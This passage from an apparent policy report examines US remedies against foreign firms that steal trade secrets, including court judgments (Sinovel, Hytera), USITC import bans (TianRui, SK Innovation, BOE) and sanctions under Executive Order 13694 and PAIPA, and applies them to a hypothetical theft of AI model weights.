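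The settlement looks even better for Sinovel on a close reading. AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018) reproduces the agreement, which describes both instalments as "overdue payment". If the prosecutors' figure is right, Sinovel paid little more than half of what it had owed for goods it received before the theft. It also got a free licence to keep using several versions of AMSC's software in its main type of turbine. AMSC dropped its cases in China, in which it had been seeking more than $1.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case*. Sinovel gave up its counterclaims in return, so some of the discount may reflect the risk that AMSC would have lost.

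The deal still left AMSC better off than seven years of litigation had. Sinovel paid the first $32.5 million the day after the companies signed, and AMSC (2018) announced in December that it had received the remaining $25 million more than four months early.

### What became of Sinovel

Sinovel was China's largest turbine maker in 2010. The Shanghai stock exchange delisted it in 2020 after its shares had traded below one yuan for too long, but its decline had begun too early to be a punishment for the theft. Revenue fell by about half in 2011 and by more than half again in 2012, before the United States had charged anyone. China's wind market had slowed sharply, and Chinese regulators later found that Sinovel had inflated its 2011 profits.

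The prosecution may have made things worse for Sinovel. Bloomberg quotes prosecutors as saying that the company "fled from the United States" in 2013 to avoid the case, and it lost that export market when sales at home were weak. According to NTD, its shares fell 46 percent between the charges and the verdict. Even then the company was worth about $1.4 billion, more than 20 times what it eventually paid. The theft itself could also have hurt Sinovel, since it no longer had the help of the engineers who had written the software, though it no longer had to pay them either.

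### Motorola v. Hytera

Hytera's theft began in a similar way. From 2006, it hired Motorola employees and directed them to bring confidential material with them, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026). Its engineers used Motorola's source code to develop digital radios at a fraction of the original cost. Hytera sold such radios in competition with Motorola until 2020.

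Motorola sued in Chicago in 2017, a year after Congress gave victims of trade-secret theft the right to sue in federal court. In 2020 a jury awarded it $764 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict as "supported by overwhelming evidence" (opinion reproduced on FindLaw) but later reduced the award to about $544 million.

In July 2024 the appeals court decided the main issue on appeal, ruling that Motorola could recover Hytera's profits from sales outside the United States. Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. The court treated this as use of the secrets in the United States, so US trade secret law covered Hytera's worldwide sales. The court upheld about $407 million for the stolen secrets, two thirds of it punitive damages. It ordered a cut in Motorola's separate $136 million award for copyright infringement because US copyright law does not cover foreign sales in the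 same way.

Hytera (2025) asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, arguing that the clause on foreign conduct applied only to crimes. The court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stands, though other appeals courts need not follow it. An AI company that ran a stolen model for customers in many countries could owe damages on all of that business if it had also marketed the service to Americans.

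The criminal case ended with a much smaller penalty. Hytera pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2025. Under federal sentencing guidelines, the fine range is the loss, which the government put at $252.1 million, times multipliers set by the company's culpability score. Hytera's size and the involvement of senior staff raised its score, and its guilty plea lowered it slightly. Multipliers of 1.8 to 3.6 gave a range of $454 million to $908 million. Hytera disputed the calculation, and both sides agreed to cap the fine at $60 million, the amount UMC paid after its own guilty plea. In March 2026 the judge set the fine at $50 million, about 11 percent of the bottom of the government's range.

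The government did not publicly explain the discount, but Hytera's finances are a plausible reason. Shao (2026) reports in *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case* that the company lost 3.49 billion yuan (nearly $500 million) in 2024, largely because of the dispute. Hytera has until the end of 2029 to pay the fine. The judge rejected Motorola's request for a further $290.3 million in restitution because Hytera's civil payments already covered the loss.

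| | Sinovel | Hytera |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's loss, as found by the criminal court | More than $550 million | $214 million in lost profits |
| Paid to the main victim | $57.5 million | $258 million by January 2026 |
| Payment as a share of that loss | About 10 percent | About 120 percent |
| Criminal fine | $1.5 million | $50 million |
| From the start of the theft to the last payment listed | Nearly 8 years | About 20 years |

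The courts may have measured loss differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, Hytera has paid more than Motorola's lost profits, while Sinovel paid a small fraction of AMSC's losses. But Hytera's payments had reached only about a third of the jury's original award, and it had sold the radios for a decade before the verdict.

### What made Hytera pay

Hytera resisted paying. In 2020 Motorola persuaded an English court to freeze some of Hytera's assets, relying on what Hytera had said in settlement talks about moving assets out of reach. The Court of Appeal lifted the freeze in 2021 because those talks were confidential. In the United States, Hytera failed to pay the royalties the Chicago court had ordered on its continuing sales. It put the money in escrow, an account held by a third party, only after the judge found it in contempt in 2023. Motorola received that money,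 about $61 million, in 2024.

The harshest order came in April 2024, when the Chicago court banned Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day until it complied with the court's earlier instruction to withdraw a case in Shenzhen. Hytera had asked the Shenzhen court to declare that its newer radios did not infringe Motorola's rights. It moved to withdraw the case within days of the order, and the appeals court suspended both penalties two weeks after the order.

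An American judge cannot shut down sellers in Brazil or Germany. The ban still threatened Hytera because distributors abroad might have stopped selling its radios rather than risk their own business in the United States. Hytera also had many foreign customers to lose. In the first half of 2025, it earned 51 percent of its revenue outside China.

The prosecution probably also helped Motorola collect. According to Shao, the plea agreement required Hytera to make payments tied to the civil case. Motorola received about three quarters of the $258 million after the plea. But the Supreme Court declined to hear Hytera's appeal in the same period, so it is hard to say whether the prosecution or the Court's decision mattered more.

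Without that kind of pressure, a victim may have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the American judgment. No treaty between the two countries requires the court to do so. Chinese courts have enforced a few American commercial judgments since 2017, but they are unlikely to enforce punitive damages, which made up most of Motorola's award for the theft of its trade secrets.

AMSC avoided the problem by turning its claim into a contract. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC's Chinese subsidiary in yuan, so no money had to leave the country. A former chairman of Sinovel personally guaranteed the second instalment, and the free software licence would have ended if the money had not arrived. Any dispute would have gone to arbitration in Hong Kong, whose awards mainland courts do enforce. These terms made payment very reliable, but AMSC first had to accept a small sum.

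A Chinese AI developer that sells its services around the world would be exposed, as Hytera was. One with customers only in China could ignore an American judgment, and its staff would mainly need to be careful where they travelled. Six of the seven Hytera employees whom prosecutors charged are still wanted in the United States.

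## Keeping the firm's products out: import bans at the US International Trade Commission

An import ban can work even if a foreign firm refuses to pay a judgment. If the firm ignores the complaint, the USITC can treat the accusations as true and order customs officers to refuse its goods. In 2021 SK Innovation, a South Korean battery maker facing a ten-year ban, agreed to pay a rival about $1.8 billion, roughly 30 times what Sinovel paid. But a ban can only stop physical products that a firm wants to sell to Americans, and a firm may never put a stolen AI model in such a product.

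### From complaint to hearing

A Section 337 case starts when the owner of the secret files a complaint naming the firms it accuses and the products they import. The owner can be a foreign company, as in the SK case. The USITC normally takes about 30 days to decide whether to investigate. It then has 45 days to set a target date for finishing, according to USITC's *Section 337* (2026). One of its judges gathers evidence, often from abroad, and holds a hearing, usually within nine months, according to *AI and Section 337 Investigations* (Fues and Garg, 2026). The agency's commissioners then review the judge's findings.

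The owner has to prove misappropriation, but a firm that destroys evidence can lose without a hearing on that question. In April 2019 LG Chem, another Korean battery maker, complained that SK had hired dozens of its battery staff and used its secrets to win contracts from Ford and Volkswagen. *Protecting Trade Secrets at the ITC* (Fues and Andersen, 2020) describes how SK staff were told to delete documents about LG Chem, including after the complaint. SK also failed to comply with an order for a forensic inspection of its computers, and the judge ruled against it by default. An AI developer that wiped its training records to hide a stolen model could lose in the same way.

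Sterne Kessler's *2025 ITC Year in Review Report* (2026) counts 25 final decisions in 2025, 14 of which found a violation. Most Section 337 cases concern patents, so this is only a rough guide to the odds in a trade-secret case.

### Harm to an American industry

The harm to a US industry normally has to be substantial, which can be a serious obstacle for a company that does most of its work outside the US.

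Samsung Display, a Korean company, accused BOE of China of using its trade secrets to make OLED screens, which are used in most expensive phones. In July 2025 a judge found that BOE had misappropriated four of the five groups of secrets and that this threatened an American industry. But USITC's *Notice of a Commission Determination to Review in Part* (2025) reopened the question of injury. Samsung's case relied on a US laboratory and on eMagin, an American maker of tiny displays that Samsung had bought only in October 2023, the month it filed the complaint. The commissioners asked whether, if only eMagin had been harmed, a ban should cover only tiny displays, a limit that would have exempted BOE's phone screens.

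The commissioners also reopened the question of whether companies face a deadline for bringing trade secret cases at the USITC. In federal court, a company must sue within three years of when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it. The judge had ruled that no such limit applies at the USITC. The companies settled before the commissioners decided either question.

### The order and its enforcement

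The usual remedy, a limited exclusion order, covers only products from the firms named in the complaint and their affiliates. The USITC can issue a general exclusion order, which covers products from anyone, if a limited order would be too easy to evade, for example by selling through new companies. If 50 foreign manufacturers had built the same stolen model into their toys, a general order would cover all of the toys, including those from manufacturers that the owner had not named or that did not know the model was stolen.

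The USITC can also issue a cease-and-desist order, which stops a firm's American branch from selling stock already in the country. Breaking one can cost $100,000 a day or twice the value of the goods, whichever is more.

Before it issues any order, the USITC must consider the order's effect on public health and welfare, competition, American production of similar goods, and consumers. The US Trade Representative, acting for the President, then has 60 days to disapprove. The goods can still enter during that time if the importer posts a bond, which the judge in the BOE case wanted to set at 100 percent. Disapproval is rare. In 2013, the Trade Representative blocked a ban on some Apple products, the first disapproval since 1987.

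Customs then enforces the order. An officer can't tell by looking at a product whether its maker used a stolen process, so orders typically let customs require importers to certify that their goods are not covered. If a firm tries to import its goods again after customs has refused them, the USITC can order customs to seize the next shipment.

### TianRui and the railway wheels

The leading case on theft abroad concerns a secret process for casting steel railway wheels. Amsted Industries, an American manufacturer, owned the process, which it called the ABC process. Amsted no longer used it in its own foundries but licensed it to several foundries in China, including Datong. In 2005 TianRui, a Chinese wheel maker, tried to license Amsted's technology. When the talks failed, TianRui hired nine employees away from Datong. Datong had told all nine that the process was confidential, and eight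 had signed agreements to keep it secret.

The evidence against TianRui was unusually strong. TianRui's own expert admitted that its foundry used the process, according to the appeal opinion reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency. The expert argued only that the process wasn't secret. TianRui's manufacturing specifications were essentially identical to Datong's, and some contained the same typing errors. After a ten-day hearing, the judge found that TianRui had misappropriated 128 trade secrets. In December 2009 the USITC banned imports of its wheels for ten years.

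TianRui appealed, arguing that American law did not apply to what its new employees had disclosed in China. In 2011 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews USITC decisions, rejected this argument by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Section 337 is about importing, which always involves another country. It said the USITC had considered what happened in China only because the resulting wheels were coming to the United States and threatening an American industry, and had not tried to regulate business there. On TianRui's reading, a firm could escape the law by making sure that the secret changed hands abroad. The majority also found no conflict with Chinese law, which TianRui itself had said would give Amsted a more than adequate remedy.

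The court also made injury easier to prove. TianRui argued that it could not have harmed an American industry because nobody in the United States still used the ABC process. The court held that it was enough for TianRui's wheels to compete directly with wheels Amsted made in America by a different process.

Judge Moore dissented. The secrets had been disclosed and used entirely in China, and Moore saw nothing unfair about the wheels or the way they entered the country. Courts presume that American laws apply only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and Moore thought Congress had not. "We have no right to police Chinese business practices," Moore wrote. Moore worried that the USITC might next ban goods from factories that paid less than the American minimum wage. The majority replied that the agency had disclaimed any such power.

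Moore also pointed out that Amsted could have patented the process, and that the ban would deprive Americans of cheaper wheels. The point about price has some force, because the only companies besides Amsted selling, or trying to sell, cast steel railway wheels in the United States were TianRui's American partner and the joint venture between the two.

Still, the majority's argument about the loophole is hard to rebut, since a foreign manufacturer will usually use a stolen process where its factory is. In *TianRui*, Field defends the ruling and argues that a ban would be justified even if Chinese law had allowed the disclosure, because the ban has no effect outside the United States. Field also thought the court should have put more weight on its duty to defer to the agency's reading of the law, but the Supreme Court abolished this kind of deference in 2024. The ruling is still fairly safe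 because the majority relied mainly on its own reading of the law.

Under TianRui, a foreign robot maker that bought stolen model weights from a foreign thief could face an import ban even if neither had ever been in the United States.

### How long a ban lasts

To take away a firm's head start, the USITC bases the length of a ban on how long the firm would have needed to develop its products without the stolen secrets. In the SK case, the commissioners found that the company would have needed ten years to develop its products without 22 of LG Chem's secrets, according to a passage quoted in Collision Repair, a trade magazine. They therefore set the ban at ten years from the date the order took effect. The courts deal with anything a firm earned before that date.

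Bans are shorter when the stolen secret gave the firm a shorter head start. In the dispute over Jeuveau, a competitor to Botox, a judge recommended a ten-year ban. The commissioners decided that the bacterial strain behind the product was not a protectable secret, which left only the manufacturing process, and they cut the ban to 21 months.

One advantage of this method as a deterrent is that the ban is longest for the firms that were furthest from developing the technology themselves, and those firms generally have the most to gain from stealing it.

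It could work badly for AI, though, because models go out of date quickly. Suppose a robot maker steals a model that it could have matched in a year. The victim files a complaint six months after the robots go on sale, the case takes 16 months, and the President's review takes two. By the time a one-year ban begins, the maker has been selling the robots for two years and has probably replaced the model. The ban might still cover the replacement if the maker had used the stolen model to develop it, but the parties could dispute that too.

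The USITC can impose a temporary import ban while it investigates, normally within 90 days, or 150 in complicated cases. Companies rarely ask for one because they must show early on that they are likely to win and would suffer serious harm by waiting. A victim of model theft would have more reason than most companies to ask for one.

### What firms gave up to avoid a ban

The owner of the secret can offer to drop the case in exchange for payment. How much the accused firm will pay depends mainly on what it would lose in the United States.

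| Case | Product | Length of ban | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI Group v. Sino Legend (2014) | Resins used in tyres | 10 years | The ban survived Sino Legend's appeals |
| Medytox and Allergan v. Daewoong and Evolus (2020) | Jeuveau, a competitor to Botox | 21 months | Evolus settled within days of the end of the President's review |
| LG Chem v. SK Innovation (2021) | Batteries for electric cars | 10 years, with exceptions for Ford and Volkswagen | SK agreed to pay about $1.8 billion on the last day of the President's review |
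| Samsung Display v. BOE (2025) | OLED screens | 14 years and 8 months, recommended but never imposed | BOE settled just before the final decision and reportedly agreed to pay royalties |

Sino Legend had the least reason to give in. It makes resins that help tyre makers stick layers of rubber together, and its home country, China, makes more tyres than any other. SI Group, an American chemical company, accused it of hiring a manager from SI's Shanghai plant to get the resin recipe. Chinese courts rejected SI's claims in 2013, but the USITC still banned imports of the resins for ten years. Sino Legend fought the ban up to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in 2017. Its parent company, Red Avenue, listed its shares in Shanghai in 2018.

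Evolus, by contrast, depended on American sales of its only product, Jeuveau. It gave up more under a ban of less than two years than Sino Legend did under a ten-year ban. Evolus agreed to pay Allergan and Medytox $35 million plus royalties, and gave Medytox a large block of its shares.

SK was building a $2.6 billion battery factory in Georgia and needed imported components to run it. Ford, Volkswagen, members of Congress and state governments were among those who commented on the proposed ban (USITC, 2023). *SK Innovation Loses U.S. Battery Trade Case* (Shepardson and Yang, 2021) reports that the commissioners allowed SK to keep importing components for Ford's batteries for four years and for Volkswagen's for two. That gave the carmakers time to find another supplier, but it would not have kept the factory in business for long.

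President Biden had until 11 April 2021 to overturn the ban. Caixin Global's *LG and SK Reach $1.8 Billion Settlement to End Electric Vehicle Battery* (2021) reports that American and Korean officials spent weeks pressing the companies to settle, since Biden wanted both more electric cars and strong protection for intellectual property. The companies announced a deal on the day of the deadline. According to Kim (2021), SK would pay 2 trillion won, half of it over two years and the rest as royalties, and both sides would drop their lawsuits and file no more for ten years. LG's battery business also risked ending up with nothing, because Biden might overturn the ban. The settlement amount therefore reflects political risk on both sides as well as the value of the American market.

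BOE's case is harder to interpret. The judge only recommended the ban of 14 years and 8 months, though some reports describe it as if the USITC had imposed it. ip fray's *Samsung Display, BOE informed ITC of settlement* reports that the companies told the agency of their deal 44 minutes before the final decision was due, and mentions a rumoured value of $700 million to $1 billion. The terms are confidential, so that figure could be well off. According to OLED-Info's *Samsung Display and BOE ended their long OLED IP battle*, BOE agreed to pay royalties even though the ban would not have covered finished devices that contain its screens, such as iPhones. BOE may have wanted to end the whole dispute, since Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, BOE Settle OLED Technology Patent, Trade Secret Dispute* (2025) reports that the deal also resolved three lawsuits in Texas.

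Losing at the USITC can also make a later lawsuit much harder to defend. After the agency found that Sany, a Chinese crane maker, had misappropriated secrets from the American company Manitowoc, a federal judge refused to let Sany dispute the theft again. Fues and Andersen note that this left only the remedy to decide. Other courts may rule differently, but a firm that loses at the USITC risks damages as well as an import ban.

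All of this helps the victim more than it helps a government that wants the stolen technology out of use. The owner controls the complaint and can settle it for money. USITC's *Commission Decision To Institute a Rescission Proceeding* (2021) records that the commission permanently rescinded its orders against SK in June 2021. SK went on making batteries. If the stolen technology were an AI model that could help someone build weapons, a royalty would not reduce the danger.

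### Why downloads escape the ban

ClearCorrect makes clear plastic aligners that straighten teeth. Its American office scanned models of patients' teeth and sent the scans to Pakistan. Staff there worked out how the teeth should move at each stage and sent back digital models, which the American office used to print moulds and make the aligners. Align, a competitor, complained that this infringed its patents, and the USITC ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the digital models.

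The Federal Circuit's *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015) overturned that order because the digital models were not material things and so not "articles". The majority relied on dictionaries from the time Congress wrote the law and on how the law works in practice, since customs officers can turn back a crate at a port but not an electronic transmission. Judge Newman dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to cover every kind of unfair import and that the court was leaving out one of the most important modern ones. The full Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case.

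An American who downloads stolen weights from a foreign server is therefore not importing an article. Weights on a physical drive probably would count as one, since the court expressly distinguished data on a disk or thumb drive. Fues and Garg note that importing even one item is enough for a case, but a firm can avoid this by sending the file electronically.

Customs also cannot stop Americans from using an AI model over the internet when it runs on a server abroad, so the victim of the theft would have to go to court, as Motorola did against Hytera.

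The end of judicial deference to agencies is unlikely to help. As Fues and Garg explain, the court in ClearCorrect had already rejected the USITC's reading of "articles", and an agency with less authority to interpret the word is no better able to revive that reading. Congress could change the word "articles" in the law. Judge O'Malley's separate opinion, which WIPO also reproduces, mentions an earlier bill, the OPEN Act of 2011, that would have given the USITC power over digital imports. It would have had payment and advertising companies cut off offending foreign websites, which is more practical than having customs block downloads, but it never passed. More recently, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, urged Congress to let the USITC exclude digital products, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Expand Unfair Import Law to Better Target China, Report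 Urges*.

### Cars, phones, robots and servers

A car, phone, robot or server containing a stolen model is a material thing, so the USITC could exclude it if the victim could prove which model it contained. Fues and Garg expect AI hardware to lead to many future cases and count at least five complaints about such products in 2025.

A product might not need to contain the stolen model to be banned. TianRui's wheels contained no secret, and the USITC banned them because of how TianRui made them. By the same reasoning, the agency could perhaps ban a chip designed with a stolen model, or a robot from a factory that used one. Nobody has tested how close the connection between the model and the product would have to be.

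The maker could respond by shipping the device without the model and having the buyer download it later, but patent owners could then cite *Suprema v. International Trade Commission* (2015). In that case, a Korean company shipped fingerprint scanners that infringed a patent only after an American customer added software. The Federal Circuit upheld the USITC's finding of a violation because the Korean company had encouraged the infringement. Fues and Garg think the same reasoning could apply to imported hardware that receives AI software after it arrives.

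The argument is less certain to work for trade secrets. Suprema depended on the phrase "articles that infringe", which appears in the patent part of the law. The trade secret part does mention unfair acts in the sale of imported articles by the importer, and a victim could try to base a case on that language. Suprema is also more vulnerable to challenge than ClearCorrect, because the court in Suprema deferred to the agency.

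A device that only connects to a model abroad would be harder still to exclude. A phone maker could move its assistant to a foreign server and import phones with nothing stolen on them. A carmaker couldn't avoid a ban that way if the car needs its model on board to brake without waiting for an internet connection.

Proving injury could also be a problem. Amsted made wheels that competed with TianRui's, but an AI developer that sells subscriptions doesn't make cars or phones. It would have to show that it lost customers or licence fees because of the imports. That seems plausible if the device maker would otherwise have paid for a licence, but the harm is less direct than Amsted's. If the device maker had bought the model from the thief, the victim would also have to name the device maker in the complaint or persuade the USITC to issue a general order.

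### Firms that sell little to Americans

The judges in TianRui defended the import ban partly on the ground that it had not stopped TianRui from selling wheels in China or anywhere else outside the United States. This limit makes a ban easier to justify but also weaker, because a firm loses only its profit on American sales while the ban lasts.

An import ban would do almost no harm to many Chinese AI developers, even if they had American customers, because they could serve those customers over the internet. A ban over a stolen AI model would also have little added effect on Chinese carmakers. They sell very few cars in the United States, and a Commerce Department rule adopted in January 2025 bars Chinese software for automated driving and internet connections from cars there, starting with the 2027 models.

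Foreign makers of laptops, televisions, robot vacuum cleaners and other devices that Americans buy in large numbers have the most to lose. But an exclusion order covers only products that use the stolen secrets, so a manufacturer could limit the damage by putting a legitimate model in the devices it sends to the United States and the stolen one in those it sells elsewhere.

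## Freezing the firm's assets: sanctions for benefiting from stolen trade secrets

Blocking sanctions apply to the whole firm, whatever it sells, unlike an import ban. In 2015 the United States prepared to use them against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking, and China soon promised to stop stealing commercial secrets that way. The hacking fell sharply, although it had begun to fall before the threat. American officials have since blocked very few firms over stolen trade secrets, and apparently none of them was an established company using the secrets in its own products.

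### What a blocked firm loses

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the firm's name, and any American who holds its money or property must freeze it. The firm still owns the assets but can't use them. The White House's *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015), better known as Executive Order 13694, also forbids Americans to give funds, goods or services to a blocked firm or accept any from it. Officials give no warning, because a warned firm could move its money abroad at once.

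The freeze extends to any company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more (Baker McKenzie, 2026). This rule is in force, although the similar rule for the Entity List is suspended.

A blocked firm generally can't sell to Americans, borrow from American banks or take money from American investors, all of which a firm on the Entity List can still do. It may also lose business outside the United States, since many international payments are in dollars and pass through American banks. Foreign banks and insurers don't usually have to obey US sanctions, but many drop blocked customers to avoid risking their own American business.

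Blocking can cripple a large company within days, but a government may hesitate to do it to a company its allies depend on. The case of Rusal, a Russian company that made about 6 percent of the world's aluminium, illustrates both points, though it had nothing to do with stolen technology. The Treasury blocked Rusal in April 2018 because of its ties to the businessman Oleg Deripaska. Its Hong Kong shares lost about half their value on the next trading day, and foreign traders and banks stopped handling its metal. Aluminium prices then jumped, European manufacturers protested, and the Treasury repeatedly extended the deadline for ending business with Rusal. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after Deripaska gave up control.

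A sanctioned Chinese AI developer with foreign customers would lose American cloud services, app stores, subscribers and investors, while one whose customers all pay in yuan would lose much less. Chinese law also lets a company sue businesses that carry out foreign sanctions against it, which gives its Chinese banks and suppliers a reason to keep doing business with it.

### Two ways to sanction a beneficiary

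One clause of Executive Order 13694 targets firms that receive or use stolen information outside the United States. The firm must know that the information was stolen "through cyber-enabled means", and the theft must be likely to contribute to a threat to US security, foreign policy or economy.

The clause originally covered only trade secrets and required a "significant" threat. In January 2025 the White House extended it to intellectual property and confidential business information, and dropped the word "significant". The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes this as a lower threshold for sanctions. An order in June 2025 limited the power to foreign persons. This made little difference, because the Congressional Research Service could find no case of its use against anyone else.

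PAIPA, the 2023 law on trade-secret theft, covers theft by any method, including an employee who walks out with a drive.

| | Executive Order 13694 (receipt or use) | PAIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Method of theft | Cyber-enabled | Any |
| Knowledge | The firm knew the information was stolen | The firm knew or should have known |
| Seriousness | A likely threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy | A significant theft and a likely significant threat to the same interests |
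| Date of theft | No limit | On or after 5 January 2023 |
| Sanctions on a firm | Blocking | At least five of twelve, with blocking optional |
| Expiry | Lapses unless the President renews the underlying emergency each year | January 2030, unless Congress extends it |

PAIPA doesn't define "significant". Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft* expects officials to read the word broadly and to include AI among the technologies that matter. The weights of a leading model would probably qualify, since they are expensive to produce and could help an adversary with cyberattacks. A less capable model that its owner was about to replace would be a harder case.

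The law also allows sanctions against anyone who gave "significant financial, material, or technological support" to the theft, and the word "knowingly" doesn't appear in that clause. An investor or cloud provider might therefore be sanctioned even if it had no reason to suspect theft, though officials would presumably be reluctant to go that far.

Chief executives and directors of a sanctioned firm can be listed simply because of their position. If the President identifies them, the law requires a freeze on their assets and a ban on entering the United States. Their firm might get off more lightly. The President could choose five sanctions that would barely affect a Chinese AI developer:

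- no US government contracts;
- no export financing from the US Export-Import Bank;
- American opposition to any loan from bodies such as the World Bank;
- no more than $10 million a year in loans from American banks;
- no American visas for the firm's senior officers.

The other seven items are blocking, the Entity List, a ban on American investment, a ban on foreign exchange dealings, a ban on bank transfers, sanctions on the firm's top executives, and restrictions that apply only to financial institutions.

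PAIPA can't be used to stop imports of goods, so a victim that wants to keep out a robot containing a stolen model still has to go to the USITC. But the law's definition of goods excludes technical data, and online services aren't goods either. If OFAC blocked a firm that sold access to a stolen model over the internet, its American customers would have to stop paying for that access. PAIPA can therefore be used against online sales that Section 337 doesn't cover after the ClearCorrect ruling.

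It is less certain whether sanctions would stop Americans from downloading a blocked firm's open-weight models for free. The law under which presidents block property exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the government from restricting TikTok. Nobody has tested whether it covers these downloads.

Congress required the President to report to its committees by July 2023, and at least once a year after that, on the foreign persons who had engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. The report must describe each theft and its outcome, and sensitive details can go in a classified annex. If the President waives sanctions on anyone the report identifies, they must give Congress the reasons within 15 days.

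### The threat of 2015

In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, partly to help Chinese state-owned firms. The officers were in China and unlikely to face trial. In April 2015, Executive Order 13694 gave the government a way to punish firms that benefited from such hacking. JD Supra's *President Obama Issues New Executive Order Authorizing Sanctions Against Cyber Attackers* quotes Obama's homeland security adviser saying sanctions could "remove a powerful economic motivation" for hacking.

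At the end of August 2015, the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals that had benefited from hacking. President Xi was due in Washington within weeks. China quickly sent its top domestic security official, Meng Jianzhu, for talks, and Chinese police reportedly arrested several hackers the Americans had identified.

On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. They didn't promise to stop spying on each other's governments or armed forces. Obama held back the sanctions. The following June, *Obama's Cyber Executive Order Remains Unused* (Martin and Inserra, 2016) noted that nobody had yet been sanctioned under the order.

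The timing suggests that the threat helped produce the agreement. China had denied hacking companies and had not accepted that stealing secrets for business was different from ordinary espionage. It changed its position within a month of the reports about sanctions. But Xi also wanted a successful state visit, so a firm facing the same threat at another time might have had a government less eager to settle.

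It's harder to show that the agreement reduced the hacking. FireEye, an American security company, published the best-known count in June 2016. It covered 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or supported Chinese state interests. The number of networks these groups were actively breaking into had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement and well before the executive order that made it possible to threaten sanctions.

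Besides the agreement, FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and earlier American measures such as the 2014 indictment. The reorganisation could have reduced commercial hacking even without foreign pressure, because Xi was trying to tighten control over military units and stamp out corruption, and some hackers may have been stealing secrets for private profit.

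Better concealment may also explain some of the fall. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. Responsibility for much of China's hacking was also moving from the military to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more careful. A quieter operation against a few valuable targets could do as much damage as dozens of clumsy ones. Still, concealment alone probably can't explain a drop of 90 percent, and American officials with access to other intelligence also thought commercial hacking had fallen.

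The hacking never stopped completely. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement, starting the day after Xi and Obama announced it. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016.

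Later evidence suggests that Chinese commercial hacking increased again. In 2017 US prosecutors charged three people at a Chinese security company with hacking several businesses, including Trimble, an American maker of satellite navigation equipment. They allegedly took Trimble's commercial files in January 2016. The indictment didn't accuse the Chinese government. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that attacks had dropped dramatically after the 2015 US-China agreement but that China was now well outside its terms. A month later, prosecutors charged two hackers who had allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security to break into technology service companies and, through them, their clients.

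By 2018 the United States and China were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from keeping a promise to Washington. The United States had also charged hackers without sanctioning the companies that used the stolen secrets. If Chinese officials had expected such sanctions in 2015, they had good reason to doubt the threat three years later.

Most plausibly, the threat sped up a decline that was already under way and perhaps prolonged it for a year or two. Any effect it had came through a government that could give orders to many of the hackers. Nobody has shown that a Chinese company turned down stolen secrets because it feared losing its bank accounts. The agreement did not cover theft by employees. Jinhua's deal with UMC, which allegedly relied on former Micron employees, came only eight months later.

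### Operation Zero

Peter Williams, an Australian, was a general manager at Trenchant, which belongs to the American defence contractor L3Harris and develops hacking tools for the US government and close allies. The U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes how he stole eight "zero-day exploits" between 2022 and 2025. These are ways of breaking into software through flaws that nobody has fixed. He sold the exploits for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that openly advertised to the Russian government.

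Operation Zero then sold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US* (2026). Hansen's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* adds that the firm offered million-dollar rewards for flaws in American software and marketed its products to customers outside NATO.

On 24 February 2026, an American judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The same day, the government sanctioned seven parties. It used PAIPA for the first time, against three of them: Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and Special Technology Services, a company Zelenyuk set up in the United Arab Emirates. OFAC blocked all seven under Executive Order 13694. The other four were Zelenyuk's assistant, two associates, and a second brokerage belonging to one of the associates.

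PAIPA added little to the punishment. The State Department chose blocking, the limit on loans, and the bans on foreign exchange, bank transfers and American investment, but a firm that is already blocked can't make most of those transactions anyway.

The government listed Operation Zero and Zelenyuk under the order's clause on activities that involve "causing a misappropriation", rather than its clause about receiving or using stolen information (OFAC, 2026). The clause it used fits a broker that pays an insider to steal, so the listing is less informative about a firm that buys the technology later.

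Operation Zero is legally a beneficiary because it profited from the theft. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) treats the case as a sign that PAIPA covers middlemen as well as thieves. However, the broker had little in common with a company that might build a stolen AI model into its products. It dealt in secret tools, took no part in ordinary Western commerce and paid Williams in cryptocurrency. The State Department thought Zelenyuk had created the Emirati company partly to get around existing sanctions on Russian bank accounts, so the business was already adapting to work without American banks.

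The buyer of the tools would be a closer comparison, but the government did not name the buyer or announce sanctions on it. If a broker sold stolen model weights, sanctions on the broker might make other sales harder, but they would not affect the firm that already had a copy.

### Why PAIPA went unused for three years

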